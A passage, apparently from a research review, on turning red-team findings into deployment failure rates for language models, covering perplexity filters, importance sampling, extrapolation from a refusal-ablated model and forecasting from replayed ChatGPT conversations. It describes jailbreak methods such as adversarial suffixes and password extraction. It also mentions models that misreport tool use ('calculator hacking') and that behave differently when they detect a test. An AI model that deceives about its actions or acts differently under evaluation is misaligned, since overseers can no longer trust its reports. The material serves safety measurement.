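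Typing errors are the most awkward case for discarding high-perplexity findings, because they are common, raise perplexity and can make a model fail. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) added random typing errors to questions that invite popular misconceptions, to find versions that lowered a model's stated confidence. In one set-up, the errors changed 73% of the answers that Llama 3 8B had originally got right. They tried more than 20 versions of a typical question, so a user who makes one slip runs a much smaller risk. Still, ordinary users could trigger these failures by accident, and a strict perplexity threshold might remove them from the risk estimate along with finding A.

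Even correctly spelled queries often aren't well-formed sentences. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), only 21.0% of 1,000 real queries to a Danish question-answering system were well-formed sentences, while 40.4% were strings of keywords and 8.8% were single words. Short fragments give a model little context for predicting the next token, so they tend to have high perplexity.

This makes the 99.9% figure for the bigram filter less convincing. Boreiko and colleagues confirmed it on 27,630 prompts from a cleaned-up collection of instructions, all at least 16 tokens long. Half of the Danish queries had five words or fewer. The test doesn't show whether the filter handles such queries well, because it used only long, tidy prompts.

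With image generators, the perplexities of safe and unsafe prompts can overlap almost completely. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on safe prompts and on prompts from an attack that spreads a forbidden request over several turns. At a threshold of 400, the filter flagged safe prompts at least as often as unsafe ones. At 1,000, it flagged fewer safe prompts but missed more than 80% of the unsafe ones.

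### Nonsense in public chat logs

Counting the nonsense inputs in chat logs would be a more direct way to find out how often ordinary users send them. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their chats, and released a log of one million conversations. Researchers have since used the log in many studies of what people ask, but they tend to remove odd inputs before counting.

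*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, drew its sample of 100,000 conversations only after removing those that the model had refused at once, generally because the input was invalid, and those that the log's own labels marked as unclassifiable. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a study of health questions, treated uninterpretable or gibberish messages as one type of out-of-scope message and dropped any conversation in which more than half of the user's messages were out of scope. Both choices make sense for studies of real conversations, but the scarcity of nonsense in the cleaned data is not evidence that users rarely send it.

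Inputs labelled "meaningless" may not be gibberish. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) reports 114 "meaningless" exchanges among 10,535 conversations with a Nepali chatbot, or about 1%, but the examples it gives are "hi" and "hello", which are readable, common and harmless.

Perplexity also can't capture how often an input is repeated in the raw logs. A later, larger version of WildChat contained 1,016,665 English conversations after exact duplicates were removed. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out frequently repeated queries, which left only 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in daily traffic in the same log and attributes much of that traffic to something other than conversation. People copy prompts from each other, and programs send the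 same text thousands of times. A string's perplexity is the same whether one person sends it or a million do, so even an extreme score can't rule out that the string has become common.

### How far perplexity supports premise 2

Perplexity is good evidence for the narrow claim that someone writing normally will not compose a particular string. That claim is about as safe as any in this field for a suffix with a bigram perplexity of 12 million in a product whose users write English.

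Premise 2 is about the whole failure region. The string a red team finds may not be typical of that region, because the search did not favor readable strings. The adapted random search succeeded nearly as often as the original, so the perplexity of the first string found is a poor guide to which other strings would cause the same failure.

Suppose, though, that A's region lies entirely above a perplexity threshold that 99.9% of ordinary queries fall below. The region can then receive at most 0.1% of those queries, or 10,000 a day. At A's success rate of 80%, that means up to 8,000 failures a day, 400 times as many as B causes. That figure is absurdly high because ordinary users have no motive to send A and would hardly ever type it by accident, but we can't learn either fact from the perplexity score.

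The score is more useful for deciding which queries to read. The developer could take the 10,000 high-scoring queries from a day's log and have people check a random 3,000. They would probably find Finnish questions, error messages and Base64. If they found no harmful request with junk attached, the developer could be 95% confident that such requests made up no more than about 0.1% of the 10,000, or ten a day. A would then contribute at most eight failures a day, fewer than B's 20.

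## Converting test failures into rates by importance sampling

Reading logged queries is a poor way to measure a very rare failure. The check on A covered 3,000 queries and still could not rule out as many as eight failures a day. Red teams find many failures, but only because they search for them, so their success rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter one.

Importance sampling is a statistical method for converting test failures into a failure rate for real use. A tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for how much more often it occurs in the test than in real use. Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) gives the collapse of an insurance company and electrical blackouts as examples of events rare enough to need this method. If it worked for gibberish triggers, a developer would not need a perplexity threshold, because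 each failure would count in proportion to its frequency in real use.

### The estimator

Let p(x) be the probability that a query in deployment is x, and let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in deployment is the sum of p(x) · f(x) over every possible query, which is far too many to add up. But the sum stays the same if we multiply and divide each term by q(x), the probability that the tester draws x:

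μ = Σₓ p(x) · f(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) over inputs drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n inputs from q and calculate

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · f(xᵢ)

Each failure counts as p/q instead of 1. (This q is standard notation and is unrelated to the elicitation probability in the risk formula.) If the model's replies are partly random, the tester can run each input once and record whether the reply was harmful, and the average will still be correct in expectation.

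Suppose the model always fails on a kind of question that makes up one in a million ordinary queries. A tester who drew 1,000 queries from ordinary traffic would almost certainly see none. If the tester instead samples from a distribution q that produces such questions 1% of the time, 1,000 draws will yield about ten failures. Each has a weight of 10^-6 / 0.01, or 10^-4. The ten weights sum to 10^-3, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 10^-6.

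Now suppose that 500 of 1,000 draws come from a gibberish region whose probability in ordinary use is 10^-80. The model fails on all 500, and each failure has a weight of 2 × 10^-80. Together they add only 10^-80 to the estimate, so half the draws were wasted. If one batch of 1,000 draws contained both kinds of failure, its attack success rate would be 51%, but the estimated failure rate would still be one in a million.

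For finding B, the method gives the correct estimate. If one draw in ten is a B question, 1,000 draws contain about 100 of them and the model fails on two. Each failure has a weight of 10^-4 / 0.1, or 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is two in a million, or 20 failures a day. This estimate is imprecise, though, because a tester who expects two failures could easily see none or four, and would then report zero or 40 failures a day.

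This is the best numerical case for premise 2, because the gibberish failures lose their influence without anyone declaring them unnatural. But the weight is accurate only if p is. A language model can estimate p for text that people compose, and its estimate for nonsense will be tiny. If people instead copy the string from a website, and it appears in one in 10 million ordinary queries, the correct p is 10^-7 and the same 500 failures add one failure a day.

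The tester can correct such a mistake without repeating the test. Owen points out that the same draws can be reused for many distributions, since only the weights change. A developer could weight one batch of failures by the ordinary-use distribution and again by the attacker distribution, though it may not be possible to specify the attacker distribution.

### Missed failures and unequal weights

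The estimator works only if the tester has some chance of drawing every input that occurs in deployment and causes a failure. Statisticians call this the support condition. If q is zero for some of those inputs, the estimate omits them and is too low. A search that produces only nonsense suffixes will never produce a B question, so reweighting its results could not reveal B.

Giving every failure some chance of being sampled isn't always enough in practice. In one of Owen's examples, a computer draws two numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, and a "failure" occurs if either exceeds 6. An adaptive program draws 1,000 pairs at a time and, after each round, shifts its sampling towards the failures it has come closest to. After ten rounds, it samples almost entirely from one of the two ways to fail. Its estimate is about half the true value, and nothing in the draws shows that the other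 half is missing. Red teams that follow up their most promising attacks run the same risk.

The tester can partly fix this by drawing some inputs from p itself. If one draw in ten comes from real traffic, no weight can exceed ten, and the tester has some chance of finding any failure that users encounter, though the chance is small if the failure is rare.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws needed when q is well chosen. By Owen's formula, plain sampling needs about 100/ε draws to estimate a failure rate of ε to within roughly 10%, or about 100 million draws for a rate of one in a million. If q produces the failures 1% of the time, as in the first case, 10,000 draws are enough.

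The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as deployment does. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the rate, but comparing it with a program that prints one reliable jailbreak over and over shows that attack success rate is a poor measure of a test's usefulness. Both have a success rate of 100%, but the program can't be used to estimate anything beyond that one jailbreak.

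A badly chosen q produces very unequal weights, and a few draws then determine the whole estimate. The usual check is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of draw i. It equals n if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate.

Owen illustrates this with a software project of ten tasks, each of random length, which should take about 18 days on average. It took more than 70 days in two of 10,000 plain simulations. Owen then made every task four times longer and reweighted the results, but one of the 10,000 simulations had 43% of the weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470 and the estimated chance of taking more than 70 days was 3.2 in 100,000, about a sixth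 of the rate in the plain simulations.

Text is a harder case than a ten-task project because the mismatch between p and q multiplies with every token. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over inputs from p. Suppose deployment queries are typically twice as probable per token under p as under q. The tester then needs about 2^20 draws, or a million, for 20-token queries and about 10^30 for 100-token queries.

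Testers sometimes cap extreme weights, a technique that *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes. Capping makes the estimate steadier, but it can only lower a failure's weight, so it biases the estimated failure rate downwards and can make a model seem safer than it is.

A high effective sample size can also be misleading. The 500 gibberish failures above all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible. A tester who had drawn only those prompts would report a failure rate of 10^-80 with apparent precision, without having tested any question that people ask.

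### Why most red-team searches can't supply weights

Most red teaming is debug testing, which *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) calls "failure search". Its results could still be used to estimate risk if each were weighted by the input's probability in deployment divided by its probability of being sampled in the test, but usually neither probability is available.

Testers can't calculate p for real users, because there is no formula for what people type. Red teams also lack q because of how they search for failures. The 2023 suffix search, for example, keeps only the best of many token swaps. To weight the final suffix, a tester would need the probability that the whole procedure ends on that exact string, summed over every sequence of swaps that could lead to it. Repeating the search doesn't help much. If 1,000 runs produce 1,000 different strings, the tester learns only that each one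 was unlikely.

Making the search deterministic doesn't help either. A search that always ends on the same string has q = 1 for that string and q = 0 for all others, so the estimator returns the string's probability in deployment, perhaps 10^-80. This is a lower bound on the failure rate, but a developer needs the total probability of all strings that trigger the failure, and the search has sampled only one.

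A red team that uses a language model to write its attacks is better placed to use importance sampling, because it can calculate q(x) by multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to each token. Two common practices interfere with this. If the model writes 100 prompts and the team reports only the most successful one, the probability of reporting a prompt differs from the probability of writing it, which is what q(x) measures. Training the attacking model purely for success also causes problems, because it tends to concentrate the model on a few prompts and leave it unlikely to find most failures.

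*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) replaces the second practice by training the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to the toxicity it provokes, rather than to maximize the expected toxicity of the replies. The attacker should therefore keep producing mildly successful prompts as well as the best ones. Testers can find more failures this way, but a nonsense prompt still gets as much probability as an everyday one that provokes an equally toxic reply.

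The investigator agents that Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained come closer to the ideal q. Their score rewards success, variety and the probability of the prompt. If variety means the entropy of the attacker's distribution, and β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the attacker with the highest possible score samples each prompt x with probability proportional to p(x) · p(y | x). This is ideal for estimating how often the target text y would appear, if the model's own p(x) fairly describes what users type. A real attacker only approximates this distribution, but the weights of its prompts could still be computed.

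Without weights, an attack success rate depends as much on the red team as on the model being tested. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) used seven language models to write 1,000 attacks each, and ranked four chatbots by how often the attacks drew out toxic replies about women. The results depended heavily on which model had written the attacks, so a developer looking for the fairest chatbot could have reached a different choice by using a different attacker.

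### A suffix search turned into a sampler

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, show that a red-team search can have proper importance weights if it is designed for them. They knew p, the probability of each input, because they used eight input distributions defined by formula instead of inputs from real users. Each distribution draws tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:", and a third English words in random order.

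The models were tiny transformers (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) with one, two or four layers. A model "failed" when it ranked one particular token as the most probable next one. For each distribution and model, Wu and Hilton chose up to 256 such tokens, all with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. They then limited each estimation method to 2^16 runs, about 65,000, which is too few for plain sampling to produce most of these failures even once.

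Two of the four methods use importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) raises the probability of tokens that tend to push the model towards the target. It treats each position separately, so q is easy to calculate.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) adapts the 2023 suffix search. It also uses the model's internals to suggest promising swaps, but it accepts or rejects them at random by a rule that makes the search visit each input with a known relative frequency, q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T). Here M(x) is the model's score for the target token, and T sets how strongly the search favours high scores.

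That formula includes p(x), which the original suffix search lacks, so an input gets visited often only if it both pushes the model towards the target and is reasonably likely to occur.

The other two methods run the model on ordinary draws from p instead of searching for failing inputs. They record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its token scores, and extrapolate from those. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but it assumes the two parts vary independently. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the target token would score highest.

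Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that is zero for a perfect answer and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. For scale, an estimate that is four times too low or 11 times too high has a loss of about 1.5. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
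| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, with the adapted suffix search ahead on the largest model. GLD did only slightly better than the constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling, which would find almost no failures.

The ranking is less secure than the table suggests. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The two importance-sampling methods often found no failing input for the rarest tokens, so their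 estimates were zero. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate. Whether it beat Parulekar and Liu's own method, which searches the space of activations instead of text, depended on how heavily the loss penalized underestimates. An assessor worried about catastrophe might well prefer the method that overestimates.

The tests used here to judge gibberish mostly had gibberish as their ordinary input. Most of the eight distributions produce nonsense, including the "English" one, whose sample text contains the words "is invent School not found from cm". This nonsense counted in full because p was defined to produce it. The experiment shows that the weights can work when p is known exactly, but the models were a tiny fraction of the size of a chatbot and the failures were single tokens. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) summary of the work,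 acknowledges that a filter could easily block a single unwanted token, and that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

For real queries, Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution. A red team could then apply the MHIS conversion to finding A. Because the formula includes p(x), the search would move away from A's nonsense and towards the most natural inputs on which the model still complied. If it reached readable requests, the developer would learn that the model complies with those too, which is more useful to know than A's weight.

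Wu and Hilton also consider training the model to make the estimate smaller. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training the model on them, which is essentially the adversarial training that developers already do. But adversarial training normally gives a nonsense string full weight, while training on the weighted estimate would give it almost no influence.

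This is why they remain interested in extrapolation despite its worse scores. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function that nobody can run backwards, so no search could find an input that produces a chosen output, and importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only when it sees a rare cue that it is no longer being tested.

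### Reweighting replies instead of prompts

Angell and colleagues avoid the unknown p in another way. They estimate the elicitation probability by holding the request fixed and reweighting the replies. They can compute both the numerator and the denominator of each weight because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply.

The replies come from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. The researchers compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and treat the difference as a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations while the model writes makes it more willing to comply. Each harmful reply x to a request c then gets the weight

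p_target(x | c) / q_unsafe(x | c)

Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.001, and the estimated chance of harm is 0.05%.

Making the unsafe version more unsafe doesn't necessarily help. It produces more harmful replies, but these are less like the original model's rare harmful replies, so the weights become more unequal. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two versions similar. They can blend a little of the original model into every token, which also satisfies the support condition, or let the unsafe version write only the opening and have the original write the rest. A program uses a tenth of the requests to pick the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

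They tested this on the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier. With 1,000 weighted replies per request, they matched most of the estimates from 10,000 plain ones, and across their tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Reducing the number matters because a quick test can be misleading, as Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 1.6% to 74% showed. That model also looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B, a similar model from Alibaba, when each request got only a few tries, but less safe after 1,000.

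The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. It also inherits the mistakes of the judge that decides which replies are harmful.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) obtained less encouraging results for the same method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They gave several methods 1,024 replies each on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the averages of five runs with a reference figure from plain sampling of 10,000 replies. For requests about disinformation, the method of Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of harm at 1.8%, against a reference figure of 2.6%. For illegal goods it estimated 0.57% against 0.25%, an error of 129%, with an effective sample size of 1.00, meaning that the estimate rested on a single harmful reply. The reference figure for illegal goods is also uncertain, since 0.25% of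 10,000 is only 25 replies.

Liu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use an unsafe version of the model. The original model writes many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals so that the unfinished replies can be sorted into groups, by the model's activations early on and by a harm score later. The method then copies replies in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same so that the final estimate stays unbiased. On illegal goods, it estimated a rate of 0.31%, an error of 26%, though the effective sample size was still only 1.59.

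Liu and colleagues also show how the support condition can cause problems when a tester changes what counts as a failure. Using a small model that writes children's stories, they collected samples under one definition of a toxic story, then reused them under a looser definition. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, and its estimate was too low because a sampler tuned to produce the worst stories had rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' own method stayed within about 2%. Developers revise their definitions of harm fairly often, so reusing old samples could realistically lead them to underestimate the risk.

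Reweighting replies can measure how likely the model is to fail on a given request, which is only one factor in the risk formula. This adds little for gibberish, because the 80% success rate of A was never in doubt. The method is mostly useful for requests in ordinary wording. Angell and colleagues asked for 100 replies to each of 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original form and to 61% in the worst of 25 plain rewrites. A red team that spends its budget on suffixes could miss failures like these, which occur without a suffix.

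To turn such figures into a deployment rate, the developer still needs to know how often people send each wording. Angell and colleagues say that modelling what ordinary users ask would be a valuable next step. They also use their estimates to forecast the worst request in a larger set, which is a different way to predict deployment risk from a test.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Another method from 2026 uses a less safe variant of the model without calculating importance weights. It was developed on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with the refusal direction removed. At each token, a program blends the two models' scores in a chosen proportion and samples from the result. Blends closer to the unsafe copy comply with harmful requests often enough to measure the rate in a few dozen tries. The tester measures several blends, plots the logarithm of the compliance rate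 against the proportion, fits a straight line, and extends it to estimate the original model's rate.

The test was to identify which harmful requests the original model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, among those it had refused 100 times in a row. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues report. They measured how closely the estimated probabilities matched those from plain sampling. The extrapolation test only required sorting the requests into two groups, which a method could do well even if all its probabilities were wrong by the same factor.

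The straight line was also observed in only one small model, and no theory implies that it must hold elsewhere. It could mislead if the two versions fail in different ways. Suppose the unsafe copy always answers a request for a phishing email directly, while the original model fails only by writing the email into a short story. As the blend approaches the original, direct answers become rarer and the line slopes steeply down, but the trend never reflects the original model's stories. The extrapolated rate would then be far too low, and the tester could discover this only by sampling the original model tens of thousands of times.

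## Forecasting failures in ordinary use

If a developer can predict how often a model will fail ordinary users by testing it on ordinary-looking queries, gibberish triggers add little to that part of the risk estimate. Since early 2025, several teams have made such predictions and checked them against much larger sets of queries, or against real traffic after a model's release. Their forecasts are fairly good for common failures, but rare failures are harder to forecast, including some that people trigger with readable text.

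### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts the failures that could appear among the billions of queries users send, using a small test in which nothing goes wrong.

They start by estimating the elicitation probability of every test query, which shows how close the model came to failing even when it refused.

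Next, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries, S(ψ), scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score, 2 in 1,000 for the second, and so on. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect these points to lie near a straight line:

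log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten points by least squares, then extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast how risky the riskiest of n queries will be.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the log of the riskiest query's elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce a harmful reply about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A developer who had sent 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

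The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance that at least one of n replies is harmful, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its developers had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and forecast the results for sets up to about three orders of magnitude larger. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword in it. They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These are the average errors, in orders of magnitude:

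| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of any failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, and 86% did when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average must therefore include some very large misses. These matter less in absolute terms, because the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was always below 0.02.

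In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful instructions. The forecast for the riskiest query was off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any query would produce useful instructions more than half the time. The test took at least a million replies. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling to estimate the same probabilities with fewer replies.

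The method also worked when nobody asked for anything harmful. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model for a job such as sales or health advice. They then forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

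A finding such as A doesn't belong in this kind of forecast. If the developer included A in a sample of 1,000 ordinary queries, the forecast would be far too high, because it would be calculated as if one user in 1,000 sent A. Jones and colleagues similarly object to optimised prompts because such prompts can reveal failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". They add that a search can miss real failures by looking at the wrong kind of attack or getting stuck.

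Their forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

### Missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors in these forecasts come from. For the riskiest query, they show that

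forecast − actual = T + C − G + remainder

T is noise from using a small test, and it is usually positive. The top score in a test of 1,000 is plotted as a one-in-1,001 event. Its true rarity varies by chance but averages about one in 1,800 on the chart's logarithmic scale. The line therefore makes extreme scores look more common than they are, and the forecast is too high. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose line underestimated the riskiest query only 34% of the time.

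C depends on whether the true curve bends away from the line, and can be positive or negative. G is zero unless deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of input that the test lacked. If deployment does include such inputs, G lowers the forecast, sometimes by enough to outweigh the usual bias.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, calls the usual over-prediction "the safety-favorable direction". Schwarzer and Niekum don't consider it a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points in the fit and the shape of the curve.

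In Schwarzer and Niekum's main experiment with a language model, the kind of input that small test sets usually lacked was a gibberish trigger. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, a password and told it never to reveal it. Most of the prompts that tried to extract the password came from four families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32% had a gibberish suffix from the 2023 search. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no suffix, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecasts from the small sets tended to underestimate the worst leak, as they had intended.

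This shows that leaving suffixes out of a test can ruin a forecast if they then appear in deployment. It isn't evidence that they will appear, because the researchers put them there, at a rate of about one in 300. Ordinary users of the example model almost never send A, so a sample of their queries can omit it without harming the forecast.

A random test can also miss readable inputs. B questions make up one in 10,000 ordinary queries, so a random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none. If B questions were much riskier than other queries, a forecast from a test without them would be too low.

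Something similar may happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat log, which nobody had optimised against the models they tested. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the other 2,050.

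Forecasts can fail even when the test set closely resembles deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. Removing odd inputs from a log before testing could therefore matter, even if they make up less than one per cent of it. When they tried a larger mismatch in the password game, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of templates and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose 4.5-fold.

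They also argue that a better formula can't solve the problem. If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common ones can predict the rest. They instead train the model to make the forecast accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. But they tested only the kinds of prompt included in training, so a developer who had left suffixes out of training couldn't count on the same benefit for them.

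### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an older model already in use has a much better source of queries in users' conversations with that model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses them. The researchers take random ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and let the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model.

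The study covers about 1.3 million conversations. Roughly 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the remaining 700,000 come from GPT-5.4's traffic in March 2026, which the team needed to check its forecasts. The team registered a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the release. The main results use a second set, frozen on 20 April after the team made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so these forecasts were blind but not made entirely before release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

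The team compared replaying conversations with using OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%), about as often as a coin toss would. When smaller changes were included, replaying conversations was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

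One of the baseline's mistakes shows why the rate of unsafe replies to hard prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing that drew an unsafe reply rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real traffic such replies fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The challenging prompts were readable and came from real users. Nonsense suffixes are even further from ordinary use, so there is little reason to expect their success rate to predict the direction of such changes any better.

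OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, a 21-fold error.

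That error came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. When the team separated out the effect of using the previous model's conversations, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold. Users of the new model evidently made much the same requests as users of the old one, which is encouraging for estimating the ordinary-use distribution from logs. The team cautions that a major new feature could change this.

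A developer could also assume that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but had no overall advantage. Among categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, replaying was more accurate in eight of 11.

### Rare and adversarial inputs in replayed conversations

OpenAI warns that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. B's failures are rarer, at one in 500,000 ordinary queries, though they still happen 20 times a day. A replay of 200,000 queries would include about 20 B questions but an average of only 0.4 failures, so the developer would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

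More replays would eventually reveal B, but some failures are even rarer. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a run of a million. The company therefore presents the method as a complement to red teaming and adversarial tests. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does.

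Replayed logs contain unnatural inputs, such as Base64, typing errors and Finnish questions, about as often as users send them, so replaying is a fairer test of odd-looking text than any perplexity filter. A is missing from the replays because users don't send it, which is the right reason to leave it out of a forecast about ordinary use.

But the logs are incomplete because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had opted out, and traffic through the API, which other programs use to access the model. Someone who wanted to send thousands of machine-made prompts would probably use the API. The sample may still contain some attacks, but only ones that people tried on the previous model. If a red team found A by searching against the new model, no old conversation would include it.

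Another advantage of replays over artificial tests is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including coding problems, maths questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model may behave differently when it detects a test. A harmful request followed by 20 tokens of nonsense presumably looks like a test too, so A's 80% success rate might not hold in ordinary use.

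### Forecasts from public conversations

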